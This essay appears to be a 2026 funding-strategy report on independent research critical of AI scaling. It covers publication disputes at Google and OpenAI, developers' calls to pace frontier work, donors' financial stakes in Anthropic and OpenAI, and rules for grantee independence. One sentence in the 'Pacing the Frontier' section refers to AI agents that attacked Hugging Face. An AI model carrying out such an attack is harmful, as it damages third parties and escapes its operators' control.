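A developer that decides not to publish an employee's study usually breaks no law, and the public may never learn that the study existed. Whistleblower laws protect employees who report dangers, but they do little for a researcher in this position. The problem is worst for research critical of scaling, because it challenges the developers' main business.

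### Three kinds of critical research

Some of this research measures the drawbacks of larger models, such as their electricity use, biases or effect on jobs. A developer may avoid it because the results could help a plaintiff or opponents of a new data centre. Anthropic has published some anyway. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders cites a paper on people who regretted personal decisions they had delegated to its model Claude, and an experiment in which junior engineers who used Claude finished their work not much faster and understood it less well. Saunders adds that Anthropic builds its brand partly by publishing bad results, so concern for reputation can also favour disclosure.

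Other researchers test whether claimed capabilities are real. A developer that tells investors its agents can do office work has little to gain from a test on real office work. The Center for AI Safety describes one such test, the Remote Labor Index, made up of computer-based projects from fields such as architecture and video game design. In late 2025 the best agent could fully automate 2.5% of them. Developers publish many capability tests of their own, but they choose which ones. A developer might welcome a low score, however, if it suggests that a model is too weak to help a criminal, because the developer may then be able to skip an expensive safeguard. A funder should therefore ask whether the company would benefit from a test that overstates a model's capabilities or from one that understates them.

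A third group works on slower or different paths, including ways to verify international agreements, ways to pause, and AI designs without goals of their own. This work could restrict what developers may build or make their main products look unnecessary. Developers have done part of it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, commits the company to pausing in some circumstances, but it doesn't bind the company's rivals.

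*Coordinated Pausing*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI in 2023, is an early proposal from outside the frontier developers. Under its plan, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would stop certain work and notify the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would all resume once adequate precautions were in place. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

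### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Google's conflict with Timnit Gebru is the best-documented dispute over such research, because emails from both sides are public. In 2020 Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team and had written a paper with Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others on whether language models could be too big. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned that large models use a lot of energy, absorb prejudices from their training text, and write so fluently that people credit them with understanding. Gebru and Google agree that the company asked her to withdraw the paper after she submitted it to a conference, according to Fortune (2020).

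In an email published in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*, Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about a paper before she began it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for comments. Two months later, a senior manager called a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract it by the following week. She could hear the criticisms read aloud from a confidential document but couldn't find out who had made them. She wrote a detailed response, which she says Google ignored.

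Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the team had shared the paper a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. The reviewers then found that it overlooked research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. According to Dean, Gebru said she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone consulted in the review, and Google accepted her resignation. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that Gebru said she had asked only to negotiate a last date after her holiday, and that Google had fired her.

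Any reviewer might raise Dean's objections, and authors normally answer them by adding a few paragraphs. An order to withdraw the paper goes much further. Google was also tightening its control over other critical work. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) found at least three cases that year in which the company asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A fuller version of the story, Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), includes a manager's caveat that a positive tone "doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges". Google declined to comment. This evidence makes it more plausible that commercial motives decided Gebru's case, but doesn't prove it.

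The paper came out anyway, at a conference in 2021. Dean had counted five Google employees among its authors, but the published version lists only four authors, one of them as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Margaret Mitchell, who led the team with Gebru, also lost her job. The dispute drew attention to the subject. Tech Brew (2021) noted that search interest in "large language models" rose from zero to 100, the top of the scale, the week after Gebru's departure. A grant to publish the paper would therefore have added almost nothing, though money for the team to work elsewhere could have added a great deal.

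### OpenAI's economic research

The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* cites WIRED's sources as saying that his farewell message described his team as torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one colleague had also left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* relays WIRED's report that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. The team had meanwhile announced that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Its head reported to Chris Lehane, a political strategist who runs OpenAI's global affairs.

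OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company should talk about hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for outcomes, because it was the one putting AI into the world. Lehane later defended a similar position, telling Jasmine Sun of the *New York Times*, "We want to do applied physics, not theoretical physics." According to Saunders's summary of Sun's spring 2026 article, anonymous sources said that Lehane had killed or sidelined five studies. Lehane didn't deny that OpenAI was giving some kinds of research lower priority.

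The evidence is weaker than in Google's case. It comes largely from anonymous accounts, and nobody outside OpenAI knows what the studies would have found. Saunders concedes that reasonable researchers could think it too early for one of the studies, a long-run economic forecast. OpenAI had also published some related work, including a 2025 paper on how people use ChatGPT that Cunningham co-wrote. It reported that the gap between male and female users had narrowed sharply.

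For a funder, it is more useful to ask which of the five studies someone else could do.

| Study reportedly dropped | What an outsider could do | What OpenAI has that outsiders lack |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact | Estimate the power and water use of data centres from utility filings | Energy used per query |
| Gender gap in ChatGPT use | Survey the public | Usage records |
| Urban–rural gap in use | Survey the public by county | Usage records |
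| How ChatGPT steers career decisions | Ask it for advice as hundreds of invented students | Conversations with real students |
| Long-run economic forecasts | Most of it, from public statistics | Plans for future models |

The career study looks like the best use of the money. A researcher could write profiles of 500 fictional students, make a copy of each that differs only in sex or home town, and compare the advice ChatGPT gives for each pair. This would cost little and wouldn't need OpenAI's permission, but it couldn't show whether anyone follows the advice.

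OpenAI supports outside economists through its Economic Research Exchange, launched in June, which gives selected researchers access to its tools and datasets (OpenAI 2026). But projects go through a review process, and OpenAI picks them partly for their fit with its own priorities. Semafor reports that OpenAI also gave 14 outside policy projects a total of $1 million, plus up to $1 million in credits. A donor could pay the salary of a researcher in the Exchange on condition that she can publish without OpenAI's approval.

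Some restrictions on publishing may have more to do with a company's prominence than with unfavorable findings. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Miles Brundage, who later founded AVERI, wrote that he wanted "more freedom to publish". So many people reviewed OpenAI's publications from so many angles that he struggled to publish on everything he cared about. He still called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work.

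### What outside money built

Companies can also reduce the number of outside critics by hiring them. Sun told 80,000 Hours that many independent writers and policy thinkers she knew had left for jobs at AI developers. A friend at Berkeley told her that about half of her PhD cohort were graduating early to join these companies and had chosen dissertation topics with those jobs in mind. This is one student's impression, but it fits what METR says about the cost of keeping experts. Cunningham, by contrast, left a developer over limits on publishing, and donors now pay for his research at METR. METR's *Tom Cunningham* page lists benchmark analysis and models of self-improving AI among his subjects.

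Outside money has also built organisations for people who want to do critical research full time.

| Organisation | Money | Work |
|---|---|---|
| DAIR Institute, founded by Gebru in December 2021 | $3.7 million at launch, from foundations including Ford and MacArthur | A satellite-image dataset on segregation in South Africa; research by data workers into their own working conditions |
| LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio in June 2025 | About $30 million at launch, from donors including Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences | Development of Scientist AI |
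| Technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formed in 2024 | A share of MIRI's budget; MIRI set out to raise $6 million for the whole organisation in late 2025 | A 2024 report on verifying international agreements; a 2025 draft treaty |

DAIR started with little money by current standards, less than a fortieth of the $160 million that Coefficient Giving granted to Resolution. Gebru could also no longer study Google's models from the inside, and DAIR has concentrated on subjects that outsiders can study, such as the people who label training data. A developer would have been very unlikely to fund that work, so the grants almost certainly led to additional research. It is much harder to show that they changed how developers treat data workers.

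LawZero has more money, but far less than training a frontier model would take, so it can't prove that AI without goals of its own would compete with the best agents. Its most realistic early product is instead a guardrail that checks whether another system's planned action is dangerous. A funder could evaluate the guardrail after two years by whether it catches more harmful actions than a developer's own monitor, at a similar cost and with no more false alarms.

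Verification, the subject of MIRI's report, matters because no government will limit its own companies for long if it suspects that a rival is cheating. Suppose two countries agree on a maximum size for training runs. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and compare its power use with the work the operator has declared. They could also rerun random pieces of the logged computation and check the results against the log. The hardest part is doing this without revealing a company's secrets to the inspectors. MIRI's report surveys such methods. A useful next grant would pay for a trial in a working data centre, where one team tries to cheat and another tries to catch it.

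MIRI's leaders think that superintelligence built with today's methods would probably kill everyone, and their draft treaty reflects that belief. But a government that only wants AI to develop more slowly could also use the treaty's verification methods.

### When developers themselves ask for a slower pace

Events in 2026 suggest that developers don't always avoid this subject. On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day and counted 1,134, of whom 267 were anonymous. The total soon passed 1,200. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down.

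The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they wanted to prepare for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* interprets the request the same way. Nearly a quarter of the first signatories stayed anonymous, even though the request was mild and two of the largest employers supported it.

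Company leaders went further in September. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). A few days later, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he worried that AI was starting to help build its successors, and that a stronger system behaving like the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do far more damage. He thought even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

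These statements commit companies to less than they might suggest. The employees' request does not commit any company to spend money. Amodei's plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and global coordination. Anthropic committed itself to the first. None of the steps sets a budget for research on verification or pausing. OpenAI's pauses in training were expensive, but they gave it time for its own safeguards and did not give governments a way to check anyone else's. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken towards them. A funder should look there for money that outsiders can spend, and ask OpenAI for a similar list.

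The motives behind the statements are also in dispute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for it to slow down, and he objects to letting the industry police itself. O'Callahan (2026), who signed the employees' statement, says in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. Both may be right, because a sincere executive can still propose limits that happen to protect his company's lead. That is a good reason to have outsiders help design those limits.

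thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a different criticism. Amodei hopes to draw competitors into a "race to the top" on safety, but by racing towards superintelligence himself he encourages them to race towards that too. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. thezvi accepts that it sometimes does the right thing at a cost, but regards even its best practices as badly inadequate.

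Governments are the other obstacle to a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected one, and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The US government can already restrain one company at a time. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6 (Fortune, 2026). Slowing all the leading developers together would require methods that don't yet exist, and researchers would need to have them ready before governments changed their minds.

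The endorsements make developers more likely to pay for some of this research. Suppose a verification study is worth 100, loses its value steadily over 36 months, and would arrive 12 months later if a developer did it. If the probability that a developer does it rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the value a grant adds falls from 93 to 73. If foreign governments would find a study by an American AI company only half as useful, the grant adds 87 even at the higher probability. All these numbers are guesses, but based on them, the endorsements seem a weak reason to stop funding independent work on verification.

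### Claims about the limits of scaling

Critics of scaling have often argued that larger models would never manage some particular task, and later models have often managed it. The Stochastic Parrots paper described language models as stitching words together without any grasp of meaning. Whether models "understand" anything is still debated, but people who took that description as a forecast of what models couldn't do have often been wrong in recent years. Axios credits GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with major gains in science, coding and professional work. Alberto cites a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, as a sign of how far ahead the leading American developers are. That result is OpenAI's claim and needs checking, but nobody should fund a project on the assumption that such results are out of reach.

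The paper's concerns about energy use and bias have aged better, because they never depended on the models being weak.

The Remote Labor Index needs the same care, because its figure of 2.5% describes the agents of late 2025, and the Center for AI Safety already saw steady improvement then. Quoting it as the state of AI a year later would be misleading. Current agents may still fail at most of the projects, but only a new run can show that.

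Before approving a grant, a funder can ask the applicant to repeat the central test on the best models available that week, with the tools ordinary customers get, and to record the date and model versions. This might take a day. If the claim still holds, the grant should include money to repeat the test whenever a major model comes out.

### Funding the question

A funder who advertises for research critical of scaling will attract people who already expect to find problems with it. An applicant may suspect that she would lose her next grant if she concluded that larger models are safer. She would then have much the same reason to withhold an unwelcome result as a researcher at a developer has.

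Registered predictions help with this. Before collecting any data, the researcher gives her hypothesis, her method and the result that would prove her wrong to someone who won't let her change them. For example, she might predict in January that the best agent will complete fewer than 10% of a fixed set of 200 paid projects by December, while an economist at a developer predicts more than 30%. If the agent completes 18%, both were wrong, and the funder still pays her in full.

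Some psychology journals accept studies based on their plans, before the results exist, and there is some evidence that this makes negative findings more likely to be published. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found in 2021 that 44% of such studies supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose riskier hypotheses for these journals, so early acceptance may not explain the whole difference.

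Researchers who disagree about scaling can settle what to measure by working together. Dean complained that Gebru's paper ignored gains in efficiency, while Gebru and her colleagues were worried about the environmental impact of ever larger models. Both could have been right, because if the energy per query halves while the number of queries triples, total energy use rises by 50%. Two researchers who disagree could agree in advance to report both energy per query and total energy use, and each could write a separate interpretation if they still disagreed. A developer's employee would be a valuable partner because of the data she could bring, but her employer would have to give up any right to block publication. If the employer refuses, the funder can pair the applicant with an independent researcher who thinks the applicant is wrong.

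The contract should require publication by a fixed date, whatever the result, and the last payment should depend on publication alone. The published version should omit only details that would help an attacker, and someone with no stake in the result should decide what to leave out. The funder should also list every study publicly when it starts, so that anyone can notice if one never appears and ask why. Saunders compares AI developers to pharmaceutical companies, which for decades didn't publish failed trials and still don't fully comply with disclosure rules.

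These rules don't suit all of the work. An engineer building an alternative to today's AI is supposed to want it to succeed, so it would be silly to ask her to be neutral. She can still agree in advance on the result that would make her stop. For studies that test a claim, the funder can ask outside reviewers to decide on renewal from the methods alone, with the findings hidden.

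## Keeping the funders' own money independent

Hiding a study's findings from the people who decide whether to renew the grant protects a researcher from the funder's opinions but does little to limit the influence of the funder's investments. Several of the largest donors to AI safety own part of a developer. A grant meant to keep a critic independent of Anthropic may therefore come from someone who has more money to give when Anthropic's share price rises.

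Such a donor's holdings may lead a grantee to soften its work even if the donor never asks. Suppose a foundation holds $8 billion of a developer's shares, and one of its grantees publishes a report that lowers the price by 1%. The foundation would lose $80 million, enough to run the three-person watchdog budgeted earlier for more than a century. Few reports move a share price that far, but the grantee can make the same calculation and may choose a subject less likely to hurt the developer next time.

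### Who owns what

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.1 trillion, counting only the shares already issued, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The price rose at first but had fallen below the offer price by the following Tuesday, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* (2026).

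The table lists the main ties between donors and developers.

| Donor | Tie | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 | No figure |
| Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | Invested in the same round; a nonprofit now holds the shares | About $500 million in November 2025; at most about $8.8 billion at the offer price |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | Pledge to give away 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the offer price |
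| Anthropic itself | A fund that will receive 5% of its shares | About $55 billion at the offer price |
| OpenAI Foundation | Owns 26% of OpenAI | About $130 billion in January 2026 |
| Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network | Had bought Anthropic shares by May 2024 | No figure |

Tuna said in Forbes India's *Change agents* that she and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. They wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They own no part of OpenAI. The move keeps them from profiting personally from Anthropic, but they would still have less to give away if its value fell.

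The size of the stake matters a lot, but outsiders don't know it. The upper figure in the table comes from a later Forbes estimate, cited in Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, that the stake is at most 0.8% of Anthropic. The stake was about 2% of the couple's assets at $500 million and would be more than a quarter at $8.8 billion. It is also unclear which nonprofit owns the shares. Moskovitz says they are in "our foundation", while Alexander Berger says they did not go to Coefficient Giving itself. The latest tax filing of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, doesn't list private holdings by name.

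Open Philanthropy also has family and staff ties to Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy with the couple, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at the company. He led the work on its current safety policy.

Foundations outside this circle also own shares in Anthropic. In Observer's *The Case for Investing in Responsible A.I* (2024), leaders of the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network explained that they had bought shares, together with the Nathan Cummings Foundation, because the company's approach fitted their missions. Ford had earlier helped fund Gebru's DAIR Institute. Ford and Omidyar also joined Humanity AI, a $500 million, five-year effort by ten foundations to steer AI towards the public benefit (Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025)). Anthropic could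 soon qualify for the Nasdaq-100, a share index that many investment funds track, so almost any endowed foundation may before long own a little of it.

### The money still to come

The co-founders' pledge could far exceed everything external funders now spend. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* puts the pledge at $112 billion, nearly three times an estimate from early 2026. The pledge names no recipients, and the co-founders can withdraw it. The Tech Portal reports that the co-founders, and anyone else with more than 0.5% of the company, may have to hold most of their shares for up to a year. Other employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day of trading, but many must wait until spring 2027 to sell or give away most of their shares.

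A nonprofit that accepts gifts from these employees should check whether it is also taking money from Anthropic. The company matches its employees' gifts of equity with its own shares, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* reports that about half of employees use the scheme. A rule that allows gifts from staff but forbids gifts from developers therefore has to address the matching gifts.

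Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund is simpler to classify, because a grant from it to a body that evaluates or criticises Anthropic is a payment from the developer. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, which therefore makes the decisions and chooses how much to reveal. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use its equity for lobbying or political giving.

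The OpenAI Foundation has formal authority over the company it partly owns. Because the two boards overlap almost completely, the people who decide on a grant to an OpenAI critic also oversee OpenAI's business. The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out that the foundation is legally a public charity, despite its name, and doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets each year. That rule would require it to pay out $6.5 billion a year on assets of $130 billion.

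The more successful OpenAI is, the more money there is for good causes. Its chair, Bret Taylor, presents this tie as an advantage, but it is also a conflict of interest. California dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became businesses. Their charitable assets went to new foundations with their own boards. OpenAI's restructuring did not make that separation.

### The charge against Coefficient Giving

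*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, argues that the organizations meant to check Anthropic depend on a small group of funders with ties to the company. Coefficient Giving is its main example. The ties are real, but several of the article's figures are unreliable.

The article reports that Coefficient Giving has directed about $336 million to AI safety since 2017. That sum covers research of every kind, so it doesn't measure how much evaluators depend on Coefficient Giving. It is also far too low for late 2026, because Coefficient Giving reports committing more than that in 2025 alone. The article also gives the same $336 million as Coefficient Giving's total for all causes since 2011, although KSL puts the total since 2014 at more than $8 billion. It calls an estimated $37.8 billion from the co-founders "roughly seven times" the $336 million, but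 it is more than 100 times as much.

The article's most striking example is Redwood Research, which had received about $25 million from Open Philanthropy over the years. Its reported revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Charities often record a multi-year grant in the year when the donor promises it, so the drop doesn't prove that anyone withdrew support. Redwood still spent $2.9 million in 2024. The article found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic had directly influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

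In September 2026, the writer Kevin Bass made a more pointed accusation, that METR ultimately relies on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares through Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving. His post drew nearly 5 million views, and Protos reported the claim without checking it. The documented link is small. METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022, and METR has since sought donors outside that network. But METR also takes money from pooled funds, which can include the couple's money. METR could answer the charge by listing its large donors and their holdings in developers.

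### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have measured for decades whether a sponsor's money shifts a study's conclusions. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, pooled comparisons of drug and device studies. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely than others to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

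Poor methods didn't explain the difference. On most standard checks, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who received which treatment. However, their conclusions matched their results less often. Part of the difference may not be due to bias, since companies prefer to test products they expect to work.

The effect can be much larger when researchers have more room for judgement. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. Judging a developer's argument that its model is safe is more like writing such a review than running a drug trial.

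These sponsors had a direct interest in the product under study and often controlled the research. A foundation that owns some Anthropic shares has a less direct interest and usually has no say over an evaluator's tests, so its influence is probably smaller, though nobody seems to have measured it. The medical evidence does show that a funder can't rule out bias by checking that a report's methods are sound.

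### What grantees accept

METR's rules have become stricter over time. In an older appeal, METR said it would take gifts from developers' employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026, it told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives, and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was stricter still (*Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*). METR's donation page now excludes all gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

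The table compares this with other organisations' rules. Most of it comes from Transformer's article.

| Organisation | Money from developers | Gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses it, but uses their models free of charge | Refuses them |
| AVERI | Has offers of free model use from five companies | Accepts them from non-executives |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses it | Refuses them |
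| Epoch AI | Accepts it | No rule reported |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, MIRI | No rule reported | No published policy |

Even the strict rules mention only companies and their employees. An engineer who leaves Anthropic with $50 million in shares could apparently donate to METR the next day. Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, would refuse even a small donation from an Anthropic engineer. But Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors put their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit. Transformer discloses its funding in the article, so readers can at least take it into account.

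Anthropic's safety policy requires outside reviewers of the company's safety claims to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to do these reviews. An evaluator that expects a large gift of Anthropic shares has an interest in their price. Anthropic should say whether its rule covers expected gifts.

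### Purity or scale

A grantee that refused all such money would lose access to most external funding. In 2026, Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund are expected to give about $1.3 billion of the roughly $1.85 billion from external funders. That would leave the grantee only about $540 million to apply for, some of which comes from the same people through other funds. The share linked to Anthropic will grow once its employees can give freely.

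Evaluators have few other sources of funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 conference paper, traced 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards. The developers had done 68% of them in-house. A small set of recurring sources, including the developers themselves, funded the outside evaluations.

Supporters of a less strict approach reply that donors with a stake may still fund criticism, and some do. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Tallinn's money, backed the Center for AI Policy, which pressed for binding rules. The OpenAI Foundation gave $450,000 to PICO California, a member of a coalition campaigning against OpenAI's structure. The grant came with no unusual restrictions on advocacy, and PICO's director said the group would stay in the coalition. Moskovitz has publicly worried that Anthropic is moving too fast for society to control, according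 to a *New York Times* profile quoted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026).

These cases show that a stake doesn't always prevent criticism, but not what the same donors declined to fund. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". An unsuccessful applicant's word is weak evidence, and a funder may have other reasons to reject a protest group. But donors can influence a field more by choosing which watchdogs exist than by interfering with their reports, and the published reports will show no sign of it. Coefficient Giving now also recruits founders for projects it thinks are missing, which gives it more of this influence.

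Funders can avoid much of the trade-off by dividing up the work. Evaluators and company watchdogs need only a small part of the field's money. METR's recent commitments and AVERI's whole fundraising goal add up to $84 million, less than a sixth of the $540 million. If donors without a large stake concentrated on these groups, donors with a large stake could take over some of the training and technical research that those without one now support. Funders would have to tell one another their plans and shareholdings, but this would cost the field far less than asking every grantee to refuse money from donors with a large stake.

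### A procedure for funders and grantees

1. The donor discloses its holdings in developers, including those of its foundation and close family, as a share of its total assets. The grantee publishes this beside any report on those developers. Because index funds will give almost everyone a tiny stake, a threshold is sensible. At 5%, Tuna and Moskovitz would have fallen below it on the 2025 estimate and would be far above it on the highest one.

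2. The grantee caps the money it takes from donors with a stake above the threshold, and counts everyone with a stake in the same developer together. Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $4 million gets $1 million from a foundation, $800,000 from an early investor and $600,000 from employees, all of whom hold large stakes in Anthropic. No donor provides more than a quarter, but together they provide 60%. With only $1.6 million from other sources, a joint cap of 50% would shrink the budget to $3.2 million, and a cap of 25% would shrink it to about $2.1 million. A funder can phase the cap in while the grantee looks for new donors.

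3. Anyone with a personal or family stake stays out of decisions on groups that evaluate or criticise that developer. If the main donor is the one with the stake, asking junior staff to step aside achieves little, and an outside panel should decide how to spend a fixed sum. Anthropic has partly accepted this principle for its own board. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described its plan to give control to people with a limited financial stake, and a trust now elects four of the seven directors. The co-founders kept 50.1% of the shareholder vote, however.

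4. A blind pooled fund separates donors from particular grants. Donors give irrevocably, a committee with no stake chooses the grantees, and neither side learns whose money went where. The fund should still publish a list of its donors and their holdings. If one donor provides most of the money and decides each year whether to give again, the committee will know whom it has to please, so donors should commit for several years.

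5. For a few bodies that must be able to offend everyone, an endowment is better. A watchdog that spends $600,000 a year and draws 4% of its endowment annually needs $15 million. The donor should sell the developer's shares and give cash, or the watchdog's income will depend on the company it watches. Cash also protects against a collapse. When the crypto exchange FTX failed in 2022, about $32 million a year in AI safety grants disappeared. An endowment is hard to take back if the watchdog becomes lazy, so it suits groups with a long record.

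6. Before renewing a grant, the funder checks whether the grantee has published findings that hurt its donors' interests. It should compare these with the grantee's findings about companies in which its donors own nothing, and ask which projects the grantee considered and dropped.

SaferAI, which scores 12 companies on their safety practices, is an example of how the last step works. Its main funder is Tallinn, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5, so it publishes findings that its funder might dislike. But it still ranks Anthropic first, and its scoring record can't show whether that is fair. The Future of Life Institute's index also put Anthropic first in July 2025, which gives the ranking some support. But Tallinn co-founded that institute,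 so a funder should look for a third opinion.

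## Choosing between filling gaps and backing long shots

A donor with no stake in any developer still has to decide what makes one grant better than another. For a decade, the largest AI safety funder has publicly favoured long-shot giving, in which a few great successes make up for many failures. This approach and gap-filling lead to different grants only in some cases.

### Karnofsky's argument

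Holden Karnofsky made the case for long shots in his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving* for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths with another $1 million grant that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Karnofsky considered them equally good, because each prevents 500 deaths on average. A funder who insists on likely success would reject the riskier grant, even if its potential payoff were much larger.

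Karnofsky expected the best grants to be risky. A foundation doesn't have to make a profit or answer to voters, so it can tolerate failures that a company or a government can't. Venture capitalists make much of their money from a few investments. Some of philanthropy's greatest successes looked like poor bets at the time. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the farming research behind the Green Revolution, which often gets credit for saving a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick alone paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill, a subject too controversial for governments and most other donors.

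These stories are weak evidence, because a list of famous successes leaves out the similar bets that failed. Karnofsky replied that his examples didn't come from a huge pool, since each donor would have been on a short list of prominent philanthropists interested in that subject. This only partly answers the objection, because there may have been many other subjects with short lists of donors who achieved nothing that anyone remembers. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study to count the successes and offered $1,500 for it.

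Karnofsky's essay also set limits on long-shot giving. He wanted grantmakers to know their subject deeply, and he told them to hesitate before funding something that suited another funder. Such a grant might only speed the work up a little, or pay for something the other funder had rejected for good reasons. He was also wary of ideas that served "a particular well-resourced interest", because these ought to attract money without help. His approach to long shots therefore already involved asking, as gap-filling does, whether someone else would fund the work.

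### AI safety as a long shot

Karnofsky applied this reasoning to AI the same year in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would be developed within 20 years. Only a few organisations worked on the dangers, and Elon Musk, the only other large private funder he knew of, was now concentrating on OpenAI. Most of the 25 AI researchers his team spoke to seemed to have given the dangers little thought. So few projects were ready for funding that he mainly committed staff time.

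Karnofsky also listed ways the bet could fail, including that well-funded AI labs might end up "pursuing essentially all relevant angles", which would make outside grants superfluous. That was a minor reservation in 2016, when hardly anyone was funding the work, but developers now publish dozens of papers on some of these subjects.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) $3.75 million over three years. It had given MIRI $500,000 the year before. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's mathematical research, based on most of its technical advisers' arguments. But after the first grant, an outstanding machine-learning researcher gave a very positive review of one piece of the work, on how to assign sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning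 out to be extremely valuable". MIRI later moved away from this kind of theory.

The other grant gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined its board. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it would invest "a lot for a relatively small chance of very large impact". It expected most of the benefit to come from influencing OpenAI's approach to safety, and noted that OpenAI had other significant sources of money. It predicted that if powerful AI came early, OpenAI would probably matter far more than groups working only on safety.

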